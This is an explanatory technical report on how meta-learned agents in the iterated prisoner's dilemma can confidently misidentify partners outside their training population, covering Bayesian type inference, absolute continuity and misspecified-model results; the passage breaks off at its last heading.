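# Confident misidentification of unfamiliar partners by meta-learned agents

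## How agents learn to recognise and respond to their partners

Confident misidentification is a failure of artificial agents that adapt to their partners. Such an agent trains against many partners until it can identify a partner's type from a few moves and play accordingly. A partner unlike any in its training can mislead it. Suppose an agent and its partner play a hundred rounds, and each can cooperate or defect in every round. The partner defects for thirty rounds, then starts to cooperate, and would keep cooperating if the agent did too. Every training partner that opened with thirty defections kept defecting to the end, so the agent treats this one as a defector and defects. The partner gives up after five rounds of one-sided cooperation, and both defect for the remaining sixty-five.

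The other player in such a game is the agent's partner, or co-player. The partner's policy gives the probability of each of its moves after any history of play, and the agent does not know this policy in advance. Misidentification means acting as if the partner had a different policy from its actual one.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The game in this example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between self-interested players. Both players move at the same time. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* describes this kind of game as the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player receives a larger benefit, in this case 2.

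In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does (2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Repetition changes this, because a move now can affect how the partner plays later. If a partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for good, defecting at once earns 2 and then nothing, whereas steady cooperation earns 1 a round, or 100 over a hundred rounds. When the game repeats endlessly, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is a pair of players who each copy the other's last move. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that the copying pair earns strictly more.

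This reasoning runs into a problem when both players know which round is last. Nothing follows round 100, so defection is the better move there. Play in round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so defection is better in round 99 too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The Alignment Forum's entry *prisoners dilemma* gives this backward-induction argument and adds that people have challenged it in many ways. Real players seem not to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts informal experiments by Howard Raiffa, from around 1951, in which neither tutored nor untutored subjects played as the argument predicts.

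Policies for the repeated game can be arbitrarily complicated, so researchers often restrict themselves to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities completely describe such a strategy (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*). One is the probability of cooperating in the opening round, and the other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, write four common named strategies this way, omitting the opening move.

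| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | What earns most against it in an endless game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Defecting, for 2 a round |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defecting, for 0 a round |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cooperating, for 1 a round |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperating, for 1 a round |

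An agent's best response to a partner is the policy that earns it the most against that partner, and the last column shows why the agent gains from knowing whom it faces. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate as long as the agent does, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting. Against always-cooperate, a trial defection reveals that the agent can earn an extra point in every remaining round by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, the agent loses one point if it goes straight back to cooperating, because it earns 2 and then −1 instead of 1 and 1. Against grim trigger, it loses nearly everything it could still have earned.

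### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning is training that produces a learner. In the branch that concerns games, this is a reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error from rewards. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe two nested loops in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Over a great many tasks, the outer loop draws a task from a distribution, lets the agent attempt it, and adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that it does better on average. The inner loop is what the agent does within one task as it gathers observations. When the tasks are partners, the outer loop runs over thousands of games and the inner loop runs within a single game.

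A recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed because it carries an internal state, a list of numbers, from one round to the next. In each round it combines the old state with the latest moves and payoffs to compute a new state and the probabilities of its next action. Ten rounds of cooperation leave the network in a different state from ten rounds of defection, so the same weights yield different behaviour towards the two partners. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that this inner loop of learning "plays out in the activation dynamics" of the network and can continue after the weights are frozen. In this report, a meta-learned agent is a network of this kind that has trained with many partners and adapts to a new one from the history of their interaction.

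Meta-learning lets agents adapt quickly, but it needs much more training data than ordinary learning. Beck and colleagues add that fitting a learning procedure to one collection of tasks may make it generalise less well when the tasks change.

### A population of training partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. Each game lasts 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for their small networks to play roughly as they would in an endless game. A learning agent plays half of its games with other learning agents and half with fixed memory-one policies, each with five probabilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to infer this from the moves.

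The uniform draw determines what the agent gets used to. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 a round, and a partner's cooperation raises it by 2. In a long game, steady cooperation therefore earns more than steady defection only if it raises the partner's rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. About 7 in 100 uniformly drawn memory-one policies respond that strongly. With the rest, steady defection earns the agent more. Policies close to the named strategies are rarer still. The chance that all five of a policy's probabilities fall within 0.1 of those of tit-for-tat is one in 100,000.

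Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of learner. One uses advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The other uses predictive policy improvement, which first trains a recurrent network to predict the whole sequence of moves and payoffs, starting with 200,000 recorded games between random memory-one policies. To choose a move, this learner uses the network to simulate possible continuations of the game, each 15 rounds long, and raises the probability of the action with the better simulated outcome. Anything the second learner knows about its partner therefore takes the form of predictions about what the partner will do next.

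To test whether agents identify their partners, Weis and colleagues trained agents only against memory-one policies, then paired them with particular fixed strategies. Within a single game, both kinds of learner moved to the best response to the strategy they faced. Snapshots from early in training on the full mixture show similar behaviour. Agents settle into frequent defection against memory-one policies unlike tit-for-tat, while two learners playing each other cooperate more as the game goes on.

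By the end of mixed training, the learners cooperate with one another, but only if they have to work out who their partner is. When Weis and colleagues identified the partner at the start of each game, by giving the agents either its five probabilities or a marker for "another learner", the agents ended up defecting against each other. They also did so when the memory-one policies were left out of training. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that adapts during a game can be exploited, and that cooperation results from the pressure this creates between learners.

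### Bayes' rule over types

Game theorists have had an account of ideal partner identification since John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games with incomplete information. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, state it in a form that suits a single agent among unfamiliar partners. The agent starts with a list of types. A type is a complete policy that the partner might follow, so it assigns a probability to every move after every history, including histories that have never occurred. It may be as simple as always defecting or as complex as a program that itself learns. Each type has a prior probability, set before play begins.

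Bayes' rule then revises the weights. For each type, the agent asks how probable that type made the moves it has actually seen, multiplies this figure by the type's prior probability, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, with θ for a type and H for the history,

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H) = \frac{P(\theta)\,L(H \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,L(H \mid \theta')}$$

where P is the prior and L, the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities that the type gave to the partner's successive moves. The resulting probabilities are the posterior.

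A small example shows how quickly this works. Suppose the list holds two types with equal priors. One answers cooperation with cooperation 90 percent of the time, the other 30 percent of the time. If the agent always cooperates, each cooperative response triples the odds that the partner is the friendlier type, so after four such rounds the odds are 81 to 1. One defection by the partner would divide them by seven.

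The agent uses its posterior to compute each action's expected payoff over the rest of the game, weighting each type's predicted replies by that type's current probability. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This calculation includes the value of learning about the partner. The chance of exposing an always-cooperator raises the expected payoff of a trial defection, and the risk of setting off grim trigger lowers it.

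Albrecht and colleagues also show when the method is reliable, extending a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If the partner keeps to one type, and that type is on the list with a prior above zero, the agent's predictions of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate. The result depends on the true type being on the list, and even then the agent may not learn which type it is. In one of their examples, the partner returns cooperation, but when the agent defects it may switch to permanent defection, with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. If the agent's first defection triggers the switch, the second type becomes five times as probable as the first. That ratio never changes, because both types predict the same play from then on. The agent predicts every later move correctly but never learns which type of partner it had.

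### Do trained networks compute anything like this?

Training should push the agents of Weis and colleagues towards Bayesian inference, even though they contain no list of partner types and their code does not apply Bayes' rule. Over a long training run, many different partners will have produced the same opening moves. The prediction that does best on average after those moves weights each of these partners by how often it produced them. These weights are the posterior, with the training distribution as the prior. Pedro Ortega and colleagues made this argument in general form in 2019.

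A year later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using fourteen tasks simple enough to have exact solutions. Each task lasted 20 steps and had hidden parameters that changed between episodes. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of random reward and must balance trying the less familiar one against using the one that looks better. For each task, they trained ten LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a recurrent design that holds information over many steps) and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent.

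For the prediction tasks, the comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's forecast and the ideal one at every step. This is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Bandit tasks can have several equally good policies, so the comparison there used the rewards earned. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents on both measures.

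Mikulik and colleagues then compared the two agents' internal states. They fitted a map from each agent's states to the other's and checked whether the mapped states still produced the right outputs. The Bayesian agent could stand in for the network very well, but the reverse was not always true. They suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same evidence about a coin, so the Bayesian agent ends in the same state after either, but a network may not. None of the tasks had a second player. The result covers only networks trained to convergence, on tasks from their training distribution, and Mikulik and colleagues left open what happens in more complex cases.

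Later evidence is mixed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, often matched or nearly matched full Bayesian inference on statistical problems. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. They trained transformers on bandit problems and tested two properties that any agent must have if it chooses actions by sampling from a posterior. First, records with the same number of tries and the same total reward for each option should lead to the same choice probabilities. Second, if the model extends a record with its own predictions, those probabilities should stay the same on average.

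The transformers failed every test of the first property except where Chen and colleagues had built indifference to order into the network. Even those networks failed when the individual rewards changed but the record stayed equivalent in the statistics that matter. The models that could be given the second test failed it in all but two settings. Each test used 5,000 samples, so small deviations were enough for a failure, and the results are better evidence that the deviations are systematic than of how large they are. On one family of bandits, one of the models nevertheless earned almost as much as Thompson sampling, a textbook method that does sample from the posterior. Good play is therefore weak evidence about how a network chooses its actions. Weis and colleagues measured how well their agents played, using payoffs and rates of cooperation. Their results fit Bayesian identification of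 partners, but would also fit a cruder rule that happens to work on the partners in the pool.

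## When a partner lies outside the training population

An agent earns reward only for handling the partners it meets in training, whether it learns Bayes' rule or a cruder shortcut. The training support is the set of policies that training could have supplied. When policies come from a continuous range, every exact policy has probability zero, so a policy belongs to the support if draws can land arbitrarily close to it. For the uniform memory-one pool of Weis and colleagues, the support is every combination of five probabilities from 0 to 1 inclusive.

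A partner can be unfamiliar and still lie inside the training population. Nearly every memory-one partner at test time is new to the agent, because two random draws almost never produce the same five numbers, but the agent was trained to cope with new partners. Rare policies such as tit-for-tat and always-defect are harder. They sit at corners of the range, where few draws come near them, so the agent gets little practice with them. An ideal Bayesian whose prior is the uniform draw can still learn to predict them. If a partner has answered mutual defection with defection all *n* times, this Bayesian expects cooperation after the next mutual defection with probability 1/(*n* + 2), which falls to 1 in 31 after 29 replies.

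Outside the support are policies that no choice of the five probabilities can imitate.

| Partner | In the memory-one pool? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Yes | All five probabilities are 0 |
| Tit-for-tat that slips one time in ten | Yes | The probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Defects only after two defections in a row | No | It needs to remember two rounds |
| Tit-for-tat until round 90, then always-defect | No | It counts rounds |
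| Always-defect for 30 rounds, then tit-for-tat | No | Its rule changes midway |
| Adjusts its play to the payoffs so far | No | It learns from the whole game |

The full mixture of Weis and colleagues is wider than this pool because it also includes the policies the other learners passed through during training. Nobody has a simple description of that set. It contains partners that learn, but only learners of the same design, trained in the same population.

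### New policies and ordinary histories

The agent never sees a policy, only a history, and a new policy can produce a history that looks familiar. Under the uniform memory-one pool this is always possible. Sort the partner's moves by situation, meaning the opening round or one of the four outcomes of the previous round, and let *c* and *d* count its cooperations and defections in each situation *s*. For given moves by the agent, the pool assigns the partner's moves the probability

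$$\prod_{s}\frac{c_s!\,d_s!}{(c_s+d_s+1)!}$$

Every factor is above zero, so every finite history has positive probability. This means no finite number of moves can prove that the partner is new.

In the opening example, the partner defects for 30 rounds, cooperates for five and defects for the last 65, while the agent defects throughout. The partner's opening move contributes a factor of 1/2. After mutual defection, the partner defected 93 times and cooperated once, which contributes 1/8,930. After its own one-sided cooperation, it cooperated four times and defected once, which contributes 1/30. The product is a probability of about 1 in 536,000, whereas the average across the 2<sup>100</sup> sequences the partner could have produced is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. By that standard, the history is quite ordinary. It looks like a memory-one partner that seldom breaks off mutual defection but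 then tends to keep cooperating.

Timing also makes no difference under this pool. When the agent always defects, a memory-one partner's moves form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) showed in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* that a mixture of such chains gives equal probability to any two sequences with the same starting state and the same number of each kind of transition. If the five cooperative rounds had started at round 11 instead of round 31, the figure would still be 1 in 536,000, although a person might find the length of the earlier defection telling.

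An agent can sometimes detect that its partner matches none of the types it considers. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that considers only two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, while the partner switches at random between A and B. Once the agent has seen both moves, each type has probability zero and Bayes' rule can no longer update the probabilities. The agent can detect the mismatch because each type always plays the same move. If the pool of types includes some randomness in every situation, the probabilities never all reach zero, so the agent never gets this warning.

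### Reformed cooperators and novel defectors

Two kinds of outside partner matter most in games that mix cooperation with conflict. One is the reformed cooperator, which defects until a turning point that comes either at a fixed round or in response to the agent's moves. After that, it keeps cooperating if the agent does, and enough rounds remain for the agent to earn more from steady cooperation than from steady defection. In the opening example, the turning point is round 31, and from that round on, steady defection earns the agent 10 points and steady cooperation earns it 70.

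A novel defector is a policy outside the training support that repeatedly induces the agent to cooperate and defects against it, gaining at the agent's expense. It might play tit-for-tat for 60 rounds and then switch to defecting, or it might defect rarely enough that the agent keeps cooperating.

A partner's observed moves may not show which definition it meets. Tit-for-tat that slips one time in ten, facing an agent that always defects, has about a 5 percent chance of defecting after each of 29 consecutive mutual defections. If it then cooperates, it looks reformed, but its five probabilities never changed and it lies inside the pool. Or suppose a partner defects for 30 rounds, cooperates once and goes back to defecting. It is a reformed cooperator only if it would have kept cooperating had the agent cooperated in response. If it would have gone back to defecting anyway, the agent loses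 a point by cooperating in response. An agent that keeps defecting sees the same history in both cases, because it never sees how the partner responds to cooperation.

A partner that learns during the game has a single policy, but it may start cooperating with an agent that rewards cooperation and start defecting against one that is easy to exploit.

Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only against memory-one policies, then trained new networks to exploit it. The network trained with advantage actor-critic earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation gives each player. Under these payoffs, a partner's 1.25 leaves the frozen agent with at most 0.5. The network trained with predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9. It is not clear that these exploiters were outside the memory-one pool. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies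 that are memory-one, so an agent can lose to a partner well within the range of policies it trained against. The actor-critic games were irregular, which Weis and colleagues interpreted as a sign of a complex adversarial strategy, while the other exploiter looked more regular.

### When forecasts are sure to become accurate

The guarantee that Bayesian forecasts improve does not strictly require the partner's policy to be on the agent's list. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, use a weaker condition, absolute continuity. Let μ be the actual probabilities of endless courses of play and ν the probabilities the agent assigns to them. The condition is that, for every event *E*,

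$$\nu(E)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(E)=0$$

In other words, the agent assigns nonzero probability to every event whose true probability is nonzero. An event may concern the whole infinite future, such as the partner defecting in every fourth round forever. If the agent gives the partner's actual policy a prior of, say, 0.001, then ν(*E*) is at least 0.001 times μ(*E*), so the condition holds. Kalai and Lehrer call this special case a grain of truth.

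A partner that cooperates three times, defects once and repeats this cycle forever, whatever the agent does, lies outside a pool of memory-one policies. The agent always defects against it. The pool gives the partner's endless sequence probability zero, although the partner is certain to play it. The agent's forecasts converge, but to the wrong values. After each cooperative move it expects defection with probability one third, even though the cycle fully determines the partner's next move. Reweighting the pool would not help, because any mixture of memory-one policies gives the same probability to rearrangements of the sequence that this partner never plays. The error does not lower the agent's payoff here, since defection earns the most against any partner that ignores the agent's moves. A partner outside the support reduces the agent's payoff only when the forecasting error changes which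 action looks best.

Absolute continuity is sufficient for accurate forecasts but not necessary. The uniform pool gives every exact memory-one policy a probability of zero, so it contains no grain of truth for any of them, yet its forecasts still converge. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, explains that this happens when a few numbers smoothly describe the family of policies and the agent's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true policy. Forecasts can also become accurate in the long run for some partners outside the pool. If a partner changes once and then follows a memory-one policy forever, later evidence eventually outweighs the early rounds.

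After 29 defections in reply to mutual defection, the Bayesian's forecast for that situation returns to one half only after 29 cooperative replies to it, and a hundred-round game may end before then. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that absolute continuity is innocuous in finite games, because it ensures only that players can apply Bayes' rule. The uniform pool therefore meets the condition against every possible partner in a hundred-round game, but this guarantees the agent nothing about any particular round.

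Even a grain of truth can be useless for prediction over a hundred rounds. Nachbar observes that being certain the partner tosses a fair coin each round yields the same predictions as believing all fixed schedules of moves are equally likely. A hundred rounds allow 2<sup>100</sup> schedules, including the partner's actual one. The agent rules out half of the remaining schedules every round and still gives the last move even odds. It is therefore safer to define the support by what training could supply than by what the agent's beliefs could in principle include.

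### Why a larger pool does not settle the matter

Adding round-counters, switchers and learners to the training pool would cover many of these partners, but it could not cover all of them. For any forecasting rule, there is a partner that computes the forecast and plays the move to which it gives the lower probability. Against that partner, the forecast probability is off by at least one half in every round.

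*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) identifies a further obstacle that arises when both players optimise. In many repeated games, if each player holds suitably diverse beliefs about the other and plays a best response to them, each ends up with a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. This happens because a best response to many possible opponents has to adapt, which makes it more complicated than the opponents it adapts to. For example, the survey *Belief Learning* describes players who each believe that the other remembers *k* rounds, but who need a memory longer than *k* to respond optimally.

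Nachbar's 1996 draft gives an example of this in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. One best response is to watch the first move and then commit to whatever would beat it. Suppose both players do this after opening with heads. From the second round onwards, the matching player always shows heads and the other always shows tails. The matching player sees heads once and then only tails, which fits none of the strategies it considers possible except the fair coin. Both moves are equally good against a fair coin, so the matching player has no reason to change and loses every round after the first.

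The theorem does not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma. Nachbar's proof requires that neither player have a weakly dominant action, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other player does in that round. Defection is such an action. A sufficiently impatient player can defect in every round, which is a memory-one policy, so Nachbar treats the repeated prisoner's dilemma as exempt from this form of inconsistency.

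Against the uniform pool, though, a patient player should find out whether it faces one of the roughly 7 in 100 partners that make steady cooperation worthwhile, and defect against most of the rest. No memory-one policy can sort its partners like this, so if two agents that had learned to do it against the pool then met, each would face a partner from outside its training support. This is a practical reason to include learners in the training mixture, as Weis and colleagues did.

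*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Players who optimise need to predict only the play that optimising produces, and some of the opponents in Nachbar's argument harm themselves as much as anyone else. Under this weaker requirement, the conflict disappears in many coordination games but persists in matching pennies. The reply helps when both sides optimise against beliefs of the right kind, but it is less useful to an agent whose partner may be badly designed or may have changed for reasons unrelated to the game.

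Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) also offer a theoretical solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy together with best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. It therefore includes round-counters and learners that run on a computer. Training on a finite sample of partners provides no comparable coverage. However, the construction is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach the right answer but there is no general way to tell how close it has come. A computable partner therefore cannot work out the forecast of its behavior and then act against it.

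### Errors with other causes

An agent can also act on the wrong type when its list includes the partner's type. Sometimes it has too little evidence, a problem that more rounds solve. After one opening defection, the uniform pool's forecasts for the other four situations are still exactly one half, so an agent that defects next may be wrong about a partner it would have recognised by round 20.

Sometimes two types of partner behave the same way in everything the agent has seen, as tit-for-tat and always-cooperate do until the agent defects. More rounds of the same play leave the agent's odds between the two types where the prior put them, so it need not become sure of the wrong one. However, *Belief Learning* notes that forecasts of how an opponent would respond to a deviation can stay badly wrong forever.

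An agent facing an outside partner may have plenty of evidence but lack the right hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives the exact policy of the opening example a prior of one in a thousand and assigns the rest to the uniform memory-one pool. By the end of round 34, after four cooperative moves, the history is about 7,400 times as probable under that policy as under the pool. The odds are then roughly 7 to 1 that the partner has reformed, and the agent still has one round to respond before the partner gives up.

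## Why Bayesian updating can become certain of a wrong type

An agent that gives a reformed cooperator's exact policy a prior of only one in a thousand can still recognise it after four cooperative moves. If that policy is missing from its list, every type the agent can choose is wrong, and Bayes' rule may still make it almost certain of one of them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

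1. The agent's probabilities for the types on its list always add up to one, which leaves nothing for a policy that isn't on the list.
2. Bayes' rule changes these probabilities only by comparing how well the listed types predicted the partner's moves.
3. When one type keeps predicting better than the rest, its advantage multiplies from round to round.
4. The probability of that type can therefore approach one, however badly it predicts.

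The log odds between two types, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, make the arithmetic easier to follow. Write *a*<sub>τ</sub> for the partner's move in round τ, and π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> for the probabilities that the two types gave to that move, given everything that had happened before it. Then

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\theta_1\mid H)}{\Pr(\theta_2\mid H)}=\ln\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}+\sum_{\tau}\ln\frac{\pi_1(a_\tau)}{\pi_2(a_\tau)}$$

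Each move adds one term to the sum. The partner's actual policy affects which moves occur, but the formula never compares a type with that policy. A move multiplies the odds by nine whether the two types gave it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or of 0.09 and 0.01, although in the second case neither type predicted the move well.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) notes that the posterior "quantifies the relative likelihood of types" but not their correctness. A posterior of 99.9 percent means that one type has far outperformed the others on the list. That figure is the probability that the partner has that type only if the partner's real type is on the list.

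### A partner between two types

Suppose the agent considers two types, with equal priors. The friendly type cooperates in 90 percent of rounds and the unfriendly type in 10 percent. The partner actually cooperates in 60 percent of rounds, independently each round. Every cooperation multiplies the odds on the friendly type by nine, and every defection divides them by nine. After 30 cooperations and 20 defections, the defections cancel 20 of the cooperations and leave ten. The odds are then 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of the friendly type.

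The friendly type nevertheless describes this partner very poorly. A player who cooperated 90 percent of the time would defect 20 or more times in only about one 50-round game in 40 million. Tests of absolute fit use probabilities like this one, but Bayes' rule uses only the comparison with the unfriendly type, under which the probability of 30 or more cooperations is about 6 in a billion billion.

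The evidence also makes the agent's forecasts worse. Before the game, with each type at one half, the agent expects cooperation with probability 0.5, which is 0.1 too low. After 50 rounds it expects cooperation with probability 0.9, which is 0.3 too high. If it had kept a probability of 5/8 on the friendly type, its forecast would have been right. Bayesian updating moves the agent away from that mixture because the update treats the partner as having one fixed type.

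A different prior would hardly help. If the agent had started with odds of a thousand to one against the friendly type, three or four extra cooperations would have offset them, and after 50 rounds the odds would still be 3.5 million to one in favour of that type.

Adding an entry for "none of the above" amounts to adding another type, because to update its probability the agent must decide how likely each move would be if none of the known types were right. Suppose the agent models those moves as tosses of a fair coin. After the same 50 rounds, the coin is about 2 million times as probable as the friendly type, so the agent becomes certain that its partner is tossing a coin. It is still wrong, though its forecast is now off by only 0.1. If more rates were added, one would eventually be close to the partner's 0.6. That works for a partner that differs from the listed types only in its rate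 of cooperation, but no fixed rate describes a partner that changes its rule halfway through.

### The closest type on the list

In a long game, the winning type is usually the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the partner's actual behaviour. The first section used this measure to compare forecasts. If *p*(*a*) is the true probability of move *a* and *q*(*a*) is the probability that a type gives it, the divergence in one round is

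$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. On average, each round moves the log odds towards the closer type by the difference between the two types' divergences. For the partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.31 for the friendly type and 0.75 for the unfriendly one. The log odds of the friendly type therefore rise by about 0.44 a round, or 22 in 50 rounds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion.

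If the friendly type were correct, the log odds would rise by about 1.76 a round. Here the type is wrong and they rise a quarter as fast, so the agent needs 11 rounds on average to reach 99 percent confidence, instead of three. In experiments by Albrecht and colleagues, where the partner's true type was always among ten candidates, the agent often identified it within three to five rounds and usually within 20.

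*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the general result that, as observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes these as the best available approximations to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration, the carrier contains only the truth. Otherwise it may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never stops shifting among them.

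Berk's theorem assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. It also places what Shalizi calls "rather strong restrictions" on the hypotheses. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a more general version for random samples. This version requires that the set of hypotheses not be too rich and that the prior put enough weight near the best ones.

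Moves in a repeated game usually depend on earlier moves, so neither theorem applies directly. Shalizi extended the result to dependent observations. The main requirement is that the average difference per round between each hypothesis's log-likelihood and that of the true process approaches a limit. Other conditions concern how the prior fits the process that produces the data. Shalizi's techniques could not guarantee convergence from conditions on the prior alone. This is a problem for an agent's designer, who can choose the prior but not the partner.

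Shalizi's running example, translated into this game, is a partner that repeatedly tosses a coin, defecting once on tails and cooperating twice on heads. No policy with a finite memory of the partner's moves reproduces this behaviour exactly, because a run of cooperation that fills the memory could stop halfway through a pair or at the end of one. The closest memory-one policy cooperates with probability 0.75 after a cooperation and 0.5 after a defection. The partner's actual probability of cooperating after a cooperation is 1 halfway through a pair and 0.5 at the end of one.

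Some partners do not meet the requirement that averages settle. Suppose a partner defects once, cooperates twice, defects four times, cooperates eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. With the friendly and unfriendly types above, the odds after 31 rounds are about 31 billion to one for the unfriendly type. After 63 rounds they are about 10<sup>20</sup> to one for the friendly type. The agent is almost certain both times, and it would keep switching between the two types for as long as the game lasted.

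### When the closest type loses or is a poor guide

The posterior does not always concentrate on the closest hypothesis, even when the observations are independent. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated data in which about half the points lay exactly at the origin and the rest scattered evenly around a flat line. The flat line was the correct curve and belonged to the simplest model, which had a substantial prior. But every model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves as data came in, and up to about 100 points the average squared error was roughly three times the best achievable. In a related experiment with a single large model, Bayesian updating eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would have.

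Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a Bayesian learner may never recover. Their learner chooses from an infinite list of rules for sorting items into two classes. In one version, the best rule errs 20 percent of the time, yet the learner's error rate stays close to 36 percent no matter how much data it sees. The list is long enough that, at every stage, some bad rule has made no errors so far.

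Grünwald and Langford also explain why their result does not contradict Berk's. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the closest hypothesis usually assume either that the set of hypotheses is simple, such as a finite list or a family described by a few numbers, or that it contains every mixture of its members. Their infinite list has neither property. The counterexample therefore does not apply to an agent with a dozen types or with the five-number memory-one pool, although the closest type may still be a bad one for that agent to act on.

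*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this problem. When every hypothesis is wrong, the posterior still strikes the best balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. But its spread no longer shows how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. More data reduces the influence of a bad prior, but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

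Jewson adds that the closest hypothesis can depend heavily on how the models treat rare events, because the logarithm very heavily penalizes any hypothesis that gave an observed event a tiny probability. Suppose a partner cooperates 20 times and defects 30 times. If the friendly type cooperates 90 percent of the time and the unfriendly type 10 percent, the odds are 3.5 billion to one for the unfriendly type. If the unfriendly type cooperates 1 percent of the time instead, the same history gives odds of 1.6 billion to one for the friendly type, because a type that almost never cooperates is extremely unlikely to cooperate 20 times.

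That reversal can make the agent lose points. Suppose these percentages are the chances that the partner answers cooperation with cooperation, and that every type always answers defection with defection. The agent loses 1 point each time it cooperates and gains 2 in the next round if the partner reciprocates. An agent that is certain of the friendly type expects to gain 0.8 points from each cooperation. If the partner really reciprocates 40 percent of the time, the agent loses 0.2 points on average and would do better to defect. Grünwald and van Ommen remark that the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is often of no interest in itself. It is useful when a smaller divergence goes together with better performance on the task, as it does in some kinds of regression, but nothing guarantees this in a game.

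A single unusual move can mislead an agent, as it did the bargaining agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026). The agent estimated each opponent's discount factor, which is higher for more patient opponents. One demand was far from what any patient candidate type would have made, yet it raised the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, and the agent turned a fair opening offer into a large concession. The opponents that caused this were erratic or reversed course partway through, so a fixed discount factor described them poorly. The developers have since damped the agent's early updates.

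### Short lists of very different types

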